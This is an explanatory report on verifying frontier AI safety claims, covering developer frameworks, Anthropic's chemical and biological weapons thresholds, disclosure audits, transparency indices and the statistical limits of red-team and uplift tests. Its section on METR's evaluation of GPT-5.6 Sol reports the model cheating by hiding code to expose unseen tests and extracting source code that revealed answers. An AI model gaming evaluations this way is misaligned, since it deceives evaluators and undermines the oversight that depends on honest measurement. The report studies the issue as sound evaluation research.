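# Checking safety claims about frontier AI models: disclosure tiers, controlled review and sanctions

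## What a safety claim says and who relies on it

A frontier AI safety claim is a published statement that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) falls below some level of danger, that its maker has dealt adequately with its risks, or that it is fit for release. The best-known claims come from the companies that build the models, and those companies often withhold some of the evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines the general problem of how developers can make claims about their systems that outsiders can verify. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hold papers that make such claims to a fixed standard of evidence.

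### Frameworks, thresholds and system cards

Developers mostly base their safety claims on rules they wrote themselves. These rules appear in a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on severe risks. It sets risk thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous capability at which the company says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, covers twelve such frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The first dates from September 2023. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

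Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore spares the developer work, delay or both, and the developer usually makes that finding itself.

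The finding usually appears in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. A card can run to more than 200 pages, as Anthropic's does for the models it released on September 1, 2026. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together.

Regulators are one audience for safety claims, and in California and the European Union they start from what a company reports about its own model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a framework that explains how the company defines and assesses its thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

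Buyers are in a weaker position. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells the model directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for work such as software audits and financial analysis. Customers can try the model on their own code and judge the results, but they have no practical way to find out whether it could help someone design a weapon, so they rely on the developer to tell them. The public also relies on the developer, and would bear much of the harm if the developer were wrong.

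### A definition in four parts

Vishwarupe and colleagues needed a definition that conference reviewers could apply without long argument. Theirs has four parts.

The first concerns the model, which must be highly capable and general-purpose. To limit guesswork, they tie this to the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers). They take two thresholds from legislation, 10^25 operations from the EU AI Act and 10^26 from Senate Bill 53. Meeting either is enough, so in practice the threshold is 10^25.

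The statement must also be about safety, controllability or the reduction of risks to society, and it must be normative, a term explained below.

Third, others must be reasonably likely to use the statement to inform public governance, technical standards or purchasing, whatever its authors intended.

The last part lists claims that are always in scope. These include assessments of dangerous capabilities, statements about the remaining risk, and claims that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, that safeguards are adequate, or that the testing was sufficient to support release.

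A compute threshold alone would be easy to evade, because a developer could train a dangerous model just under it. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore add a capability backstop, which covers claims about smaller models if they concern, for example, help with dangerous activities or the case for releasing a model intended for wide use. Authors could still try to avoid the rules by not saying that they found anything dangerous, so the trigger depends only on the text. A paper is in scope if it reports any evaluation of four capabilities, whatever the result: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, autonomous cyberattack, self-replication and strategic deception.

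The proposal would apply only to papers submitted to the conference. It would not cover system cards on company websites, although the definition fits the claims in them well enough.

### From a test result to a verdict

"The model refused 94% of these harmful prompts" is a descriptive claim about what happened in a test. "The model is safe enough to release" is a normative claim, because it also contains a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Developers often put the two close together, and readers can easily miss the difference.

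The first supports the second only if several conditions hold. The prompts must resemble what a determined attacker would try, and the 6% that got through must not include the most dangerous requests. An attacker can also reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a model with a high refusal rate can still have a serious weakness. Finally, someone has to decide what failure rate is tolerable for this kind of harm, which no test result can settle.

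Under a working rule from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a claim is normative if the paper argues in its abstract, conclusion or policy implications for a deployment decision, or argues there that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. A score reported without such a conclusion is out of scope. For a system card, the executive summary would be the natural place to look.

The rule is simple to apply, but it does not fit perfectly with the rest of the definition. If a paper reports a score on a bioweapons test and argues nothing from it, the definition covers the paper under the text-based trigger but appears to exclude it under the rule for normative claims, and it does not specify which takes precedence. This matters because a developer could publish the score without saying what it means and leave readers to draw the reassuring conclusion themselves.

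### Five types of claim

The same paper sorts safety claims into five main types and lists the artefacts, or materials, needed to check each one. Some of the vocabulary is specialised. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model. Red-teaming is testing by people who try to make the model do harm, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round its safeguards. Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it.

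| Type of claim | Example | Artefacts needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set | The prompts, the procedure for judging answers, the scoring rules, the exact model version |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% compared with the base model | Training settings, the reward model (which scores answers during training), the test pipeline, the base model's checkpoint |
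| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no CBRN uplift above the threshold | The test protocol, the threshold and the reasons for it, the range of the tests |
| Controllability | Training on a written set of principles makes the model refuse 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the text of the principles, the scoring rules, the checkpoint |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope and method of the evaluation, the raters' qualifications, the scoring criteria |

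Three of the five examples, as worded, only describe results. The refusal rates and the fall in toxic output become safety claims only when someone uses them to argue that a model is fit for release. The red-team and risk-card examples already include a judgment, which makes them harder to check because the reader needs the reasoning behind a threshold or rating as well as the data.

### One claim taken apart: Claude Opus 5.5

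Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. In the executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026), the company states that it treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities, where "CB" stands for chemical and biological weapons. Three weeks earlier, the company had set out both thresholds in full in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards.

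A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon and deploy them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced team could use the model, instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists, to carry out the whole process from design to dissemination.

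The two halves of the claim need different treatment. Anthropic presents CB-1 as a precaution. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes, and that it applies the matching protections anyway. If that half is wrong, the company has been too careful, but an error in the CB-2 half would mean that it is selling a more dangerous model than it believes. Anthropic has reduced this risk somewhat by giving Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

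The summary supports the CB-2 finding by comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. The reader has to go to the Mythos 5.1 card to find those weaknesses, which Anthropic lists as few novel ideas, poor strategic judgment, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

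Much of the evidence there is expert opinion. Specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert could give). None of the specialists gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

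The results of another exercise are less clearly in Anthropic's favour. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest advantage. Replacing expertise is close to what CB-2 describes. However, a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not necessarily one of a handful of world leaders, and the task was defensive, so the result falls well short of showing that the model crossed the threshold.

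In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outside reviewers examined the public evidence and agreed that the model probably does not reach CB-2. They also noted that the finding relies heavily on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

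To check the claim about Opus 5.5 rather than merely find it plausible, a reader would have to know at least the following:

- Which version of the model faced each test. In summarising its findings on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran the evaluations on the final version. Further on it explains that the experts generally used an earlier one with the safeguards removed.
- Which tests Anthropic repeated on Opus 5.5. The company says that it may omit laborious ones, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier.
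- Which weaknesses persisted. "Several" leaves room for improvement on the others.
- Who the experts were, what instructions they had, and what their sessions with the model looked like.
- What pattern of results would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion.

The reader would also need to know that Anthropic reworded the threshold in May 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the earlier test was whether a model could significantly help threat actors, and the new one is whether it can substitute for scarce experts. He called the new threshold strictly harder to cross. On the wording he seems to be right, since a model could give significant help without replacing an expert. "Below the novel-weapons threshold" is therefore a weaker assurance in September 2026 than it was in April.

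### Three separate questions

Disputes about safety claims often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

**Can someone else rerun the test?** Rerunning an automated test requires the prompts, the scoring code and access to the right version of the model. A purchased account is not enough, because the product on sale includes biological safeguards and an outsider would be measuring the safeguards and the model together. Expert red-teaming is harder to repeat because the results depend on the experts involved. Three chemists were divided over Mythos 5.1, so a new panel could easily reach different conclusions.

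**Does the test measure the risk?** A test can be repeatable and still reveal little about the risk. One of Anthropic's automated tests asks a model to design DNA fragments that would slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic reports growing doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically. The grading can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work, and the company intends to retire the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues value reproducibility largely because it exposes faults like this. People who have the test materials may notice the flaw, but getting the same score twice would not reveal it.

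**Did the developer do what it says it did?** Answering this means checking whether the company ran the tests it describes, on the version it names, and whether the promised safeguards are working in the product. That takes records and inside access, and outside testing does not always extend that far. Anthropic told customers in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, had tested the model before release. METR's work did not confirm the CB-2 finding, though a buyer might read the announcement that way. METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and examined whether it would speed up AI research at Anthropic. Its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off, includes a note that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

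## How much of the evidence is published

A reader of Anthropic's public documents can find the company's claim about Claude Opus 5.5 plausible but cannot check it. Several groups of researchers have studied how typical this is, some by auditing individual claims and others by scoring companies on what they disclose or commit to.

### Audits of individual claims

Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, a small audit from 2026, took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. The question for each was whether a reader could validate it using only the information released alongside it. Chaudhury scored the claims on a purpose-built rubric with six fields and found that 21% of them, or about 13, were directly verifiable. Claims failed for three main reasons:

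- The wording was ambiguous, so a reader could not tell what would confirm or refute the claim.
- The developer had not fully specified the test protocol.
- Readers had no access to the relevant evaluation context, meaning the setting in which the developer ran the test.

The unanswered questions about Anthropic's claim for Opus 5.5 include examples of all three.

A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. A developer with sound tests and a badly written report would score poorly.

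The sample is also small. If the 61 claims were drawn at random from everything developers publish, the share of verifiable claims could plausibly be between 13% and 33% (a 95% confidence interval). The real uncertainty is wider, because claims from the same document tend to be similar in quality and the audit took an average of nearly four from each. The claims cover performance and reliability as well as safety. Chaudhury calls the work a proof of concept, which seems right. It is good evidence that readers cannot check most of the claims in these documents, but about five claims per developer are too few to compare companies.

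A larger audit points the same way. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. On a three-point scale, Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

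The two headline percentages estimate different things. Many models on Hugging Face are far from the frontier, and HELM's reports come from evaluators rather than developers. Still, at least half of the claims in each audit lacked adequate public support.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point and covering a specific piece of information that a company might disclose. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 89.4% of items. Companies could then contest their scores.

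The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The 2025 average also included four newly assessed companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged under 22 points. Without them, it would have been about 49.

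The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's web page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers had to collect public information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

However, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

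Stanford's annual AI Index repeated the 2025 scores in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The scores cover models that were flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they may not reflect what companies disclose about current models.

For safety claims, a few indicators matter more than the total. Wan and colleagues checked whether companies published evaluation results when they released a model, and whether they published the code and prompts an outsider would need to reproduce the results.

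| Subject of the evaluation | Companies that published results | Companies that published the code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| Safeguards | 3 of 13 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Anthropic and OpenAI did comparatively well on safeguards, each earning four of the five points available and losing the one for reproducibility.

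A point on the index means only that the information is public. A company can earn a point for disclosing a risk threshold that is far too lenient, or for publishing the results of a weak test.

### Whether the frameworks are precise enough

A published test result is of limited use if the threshold it must meet is vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score 54%.

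Several of the weaknesses bear directly on whether an outsider can check a claim:

- All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.
- Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. It is very hard to show that a company broke a promise to consider something.
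- Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, so there may be no independent check inside the company either.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own risk management than for holding those companies accountable.

The scores depend heavily on the criteria used. These come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on this study, and they measure a young industry against practices that other industries developed over decades. The study assesses written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. However, the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

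The commitments may have weakened since. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded no company above a C+ in its July 2026 AI Safety Index. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts". Frameworks need revision as knowledge improves, but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

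### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe and colleagues write that in most of machine learning, the more consequential an empirical claim is, the more firmly the field expects others to be able to rerun the work. In frontier AI safety, they argue, the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible, a pattern they call an "evidential inversion".

They describe a five-step scale on which reproducibility falls as the consequences of a result rise. The first step is ordinary results, such as accuracy on the image collection ImageNet, which have low to moderate consequences and are highly reproducible because the code, model weights and test set are available. Scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, are moderate on both counts. A pass rate on HarmBench has high consequences but low reproducibility, since developers give only a summary figure.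 Red-team findings on CBRN uplift have very high consequences and minimal reproducibility. The last step is overall conclusions about systemic risk, which can shape government policy but have "near zero" reproducibility.

The scale is the researchers' own classification. They cite the Transparency Index and an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index in support, but the ratings are verbal and are not based on a count of claims. Some placements are open to question. HarmBench's prompts are public, so its low rating must reflect how developers report their results. A conclusion about systemic risk is a judgment based on many tests, so nobody could rerun it as they could an ImageNet test, however much the developer published.

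The Transparency Index comes closest to a measured test of the argument. Two companies had reproducible evaluations of capabilities, one had them for risks, and none had them for safeguards. The count falls as predicted, but by only one company at each step. Among companies that published results, risk evaluations were no less reproducible (1 of 4) than capability evaluations (2 of 12).

The difference is clearer in whether companies publish results at all. Twelve published results on capabilities, and only four on risks. Wan and colleagues suggest the reason is commercial, since good capability scores help sell a model, while publishing risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

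Two other findings give the argument some support. In Mahule's audit, safety claims were less often well supported than claims in general, although it grouped claims by subject, not by how much depended on them. Wan and colleagues found that developers whose models were thought to have used the most computing power for training disclosed the least about it.

There is therefore good evidence that developers publish too little for outsiders to check their most consequential safety claims. The idea that reproducibility falls steadily as the stakes rise is plausible but rests mostly on classification. The problem also affects capability results, since 10 of the 12 companies that published them did not release the underlying code and prompts.

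### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

To illustrate the gap, Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They chose it because they consider Anthropic's disclosure regime the most cooperative that outsiders can currently observe. The public record included:

- a technical report by Anthropic
- an updated risk assessment under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its safety framework
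- an evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body
- a report on what the model means for cybersecurity by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute.

In the April 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to giving external reviewers private versions. But key sections of the public risk report were still redacted, and the capability evaluations relied substantially on Anthropic's internal methods. Independent researchers could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

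The outside work fills only part of this gap. When a body such as AISI runs its own tests, the results can support or contradict the developer's conclusion. That may be more informative than repeating the developer's tests exactly, since a repeat would reproduce any flaw in the original method. But the AISI and CETaS documents are both about cybersecurity, so a reader interested in biological weapons would need other sources.

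The example is limited as evidence because Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it in one paragraph, which does not identify the redacted sections or the claims that depended on them. If Anthropic removed technical details about weapons, a reader could still follow the argument that the risk was acceptable, but if it removed part of that argument, the reader would have little more than the conclusion.

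The same paper also gives an example of better practice. To make one evaluation reproducible, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 human-verified web documents instead of the live web, where results can change from day to day. Developers can make at least some tests repeatable if they plan for it, but at present they choose when to do so.

### Why developers withhold evidence

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some material private. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) lists trade secrets, privacy and security as common justifications for limiting outsiders' access. Materials from tests of dangerous capabilities could also help someone cause harm. Publication can also spoil a test. If the questions and answers appear online, they may enter the training data of later models, which could then score well by recalling the answers.

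Each reason covers some artefacts much better than others.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Weapons-related prompts and answers, working jailbreaks, transcripts of expert sessions, code for dangerous-capability tests | The number of prompts, overall scores, the threshold |
| Security | Model weights, access to checkpoints without safeguards, details that would help an attacker avoid monitoring | The identity of the version that faced each test |
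| Trade secrets | Training data and settings, reward models, some elicitation methods | Raters' qualifications, the criteria for a pass |
| Leakage into training data | Questions and answers still in use | Retired questions, a few samples, the scoring method |
| Privacy | Users' conversations, experts' names | Experts' fields and level of experience |

Companies can cite security to withhold more than they need to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 52% overall but 17% for the security of model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. Those zeros reflect missing public information and do not show that the companies' security was poor.

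In the 2025 Transparency Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, in some cases because the index prompted them to. They included Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues believe disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security.

Concern about leakage can justify a developer keeping its own test questions private, but the developer can still measure and report how far its training data overlaps with public tests. None of the 13 companies did this adequately.

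Other motives for withholding information have little to do with protecting the public. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. These are inferences, but some of the companies that declined to take part in the index gave their own reasons. One did not regard itself as an AI developer, another thought this type of transparency inappropriate for companies that serve businesses, and a third said its team was too busy.

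The spread in scores suggests that disclosure depends heavily on what each company chooses to publish. IBM earned all 34 points for information about what goes into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The comparison is somewhat unfair to frontier developers, though, because IBM probably had a much smaller investment to protect. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million.

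These reasons do not explain some of the most common gaps. Vishwarupe and colleagues list unexplained thresholds, missing instructions for raters and vague descriptions of method among the typical omissions. A developer might need to remove sensitive details from these, but it could usually publish the rest without helping anyone to build a weapon or steal a model. Ambiguous wording, one of the main causes of failure in Chaudhury's audit, is even easier to fix, because a developer can state its claim precisely without releasing more evidence.

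## Why a test result may not support the claim

Even if developers worded their claims precisely and published every prompt, transcript and scoring rule behind them, so that outsiders could rerun the tests, many claims would still be unproven. Most safety claims are about the absence of something, such as a dangerous ability or a way around the safeguards, and absence is much harder to show with a test than presence.

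### What zero failures can show

Suppose a developer sends a model n harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not come up in n attempts. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

If each request independently has a probability p of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The steps are:

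- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model with that failure rate would give 1,000 harmful answers per million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but this test alone cannot support a stronger claim. To lower the bound to one failure per million uses, the developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

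This assumes that the developer notices every failure. With thousands of answers to score, it will probably use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers, and judge models make mistakes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how those mistakes affect a result. The judge's flags include both the true failures it catches and the harmless answers it flags by mistake. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of p produces correct flags at a rate of 0.6p. The bound of 3/n applies to the flag rate, so the bound on the true failure rate is 3/(0.6n), or 5/n. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.167%, or about 1,670 failures per million uses.

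A developer that has not measured its judge's error rate cannot make this correction. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented submission in which a developer tests its model with 2,400 weapons-related prompts and admits that it did not estimate the judge's error rate. Even if the judge had flagged nothing, the bound would be 0.125% before correction, and a reader could not tell how much to add.

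The calculation also treats the test requests as independent draws from the requests the model will face in use. That may be a fair approximation for accidental failures, if the developer samples its prompts from ordinary use. It does not hold for attackers, who look for the requests most likely to work and learn from each refusal. Once one attacker finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. A weakness too rare to appear in 3,000 random prompts could therefore account for most of the model's harmful answers.

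Test prompts are often not fully independent of one another. If a set of 3,000 prompts consists of 100 basic requests, each reworded 30 times, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the developer has in effect run only 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, similarly warns that finding no risks in red-teaming does not mean the risks are low, because flaws often escape detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

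### No significant effect is not the same as no effect

For biological weapons, the important question is often how much a model helps a person, which researchers can study with a controlled experiment. The largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI tools.

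Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so the trial tested the models' usefulness and not their safeguards.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

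A developer could accurately report that access to AI made no statistically significant difference, even though the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%). By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size.

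Other results from the trial suggest that the models gave some help:

- The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A separate analysis, which pooled all five tasks, put the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times the success rate without AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

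The pooled estimate should carry less weight than the main result because the researchers added it afterwards to make up for the low completion rates. The two have the same upper limit, although they come from different calculations.

The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. A company would be overstating the result if it cited the trial to show that the models gave no help, because the evidence for that is weak. The trial also tested people in a stocked laboratory with the work already divided into tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether someone could complete such a project alone. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

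### Weak elicitation

Hong and colleagues give this warning partly because the participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. In the cell-growing task, people who used the models more did not do better. Hong and colleagues suggest that tests of biological knowledge may overstate how useful a model is to an untrained novice, while their trial may understate what a more skilled user could achieve.

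The same difficulty affects tests without human participants. Evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools or further training, which they call elicitation. A high score shows that the model can do the task, provided it did not cheat. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to elicit it, and the score alone does not show which.

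In a fictional submission written by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the developer gives the model each problem without worked examples or software to act on its answers. The developer discloses these limits, but the result still shows only what the model did with minimal help, and a malicious user would give it more.

Outside evaluators often have too little time for strong elicitation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four business days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside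 evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

An attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available. If experts spend four days trying to get dangerous help from the model and fail, that is more reassuring than no test, but it may be weak evidence of what a determined group could do in six months.

Red-team results depend on the choice of experts. Bengio and colleagues report that the results can also change significantly with the testers' instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use.

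A developer can make a low score more convincing by showing how it changed as the testers put in more effort. If better prompts and tools stopped improving the score well before the end of the test, the model may be near its limit. If the score was still rising when time ran out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### One model, three scores

Even with full transcripts, evaluators have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different results from the same data.

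METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. It does not measure how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some attempts, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose tests it was not supposed to see. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

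| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given in METR's summary |

Counting cheating as failure follows the rules of the task, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the problem honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a hidden weakness in a test also shows skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, although this option seems neutral.

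METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would appear far ahead of both.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a NeurIPS checklist on which authors would state whether they report confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty for every numerical safety claim. Reporting these would be an improvement, but it would not have solved this problem. The interval around METR's standard estimate ends at 40 hours, so it excludes both other estimates. A confidence interval usually covers only chance variation under one set of choices, and here the choice of scoring rule mattered more.

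Two other choices also move the results:

- **The success rate required.** The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs a dependable assistant would care more about the second figure. For an attacker who can keep trying, the first may be more relevant.
- **The set of tasks.** In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a revised set. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The models themselves had not changed.

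METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well be sound, and METR was open about its basis. But a reader who learned only that METR had tested Sol and found it below the threshold would probably assume, wrongly, that the time-horizon test had shown this.

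### Attack success rates

Developers and researchers often use the attack success rate to describe safeguards. It is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons between these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them.

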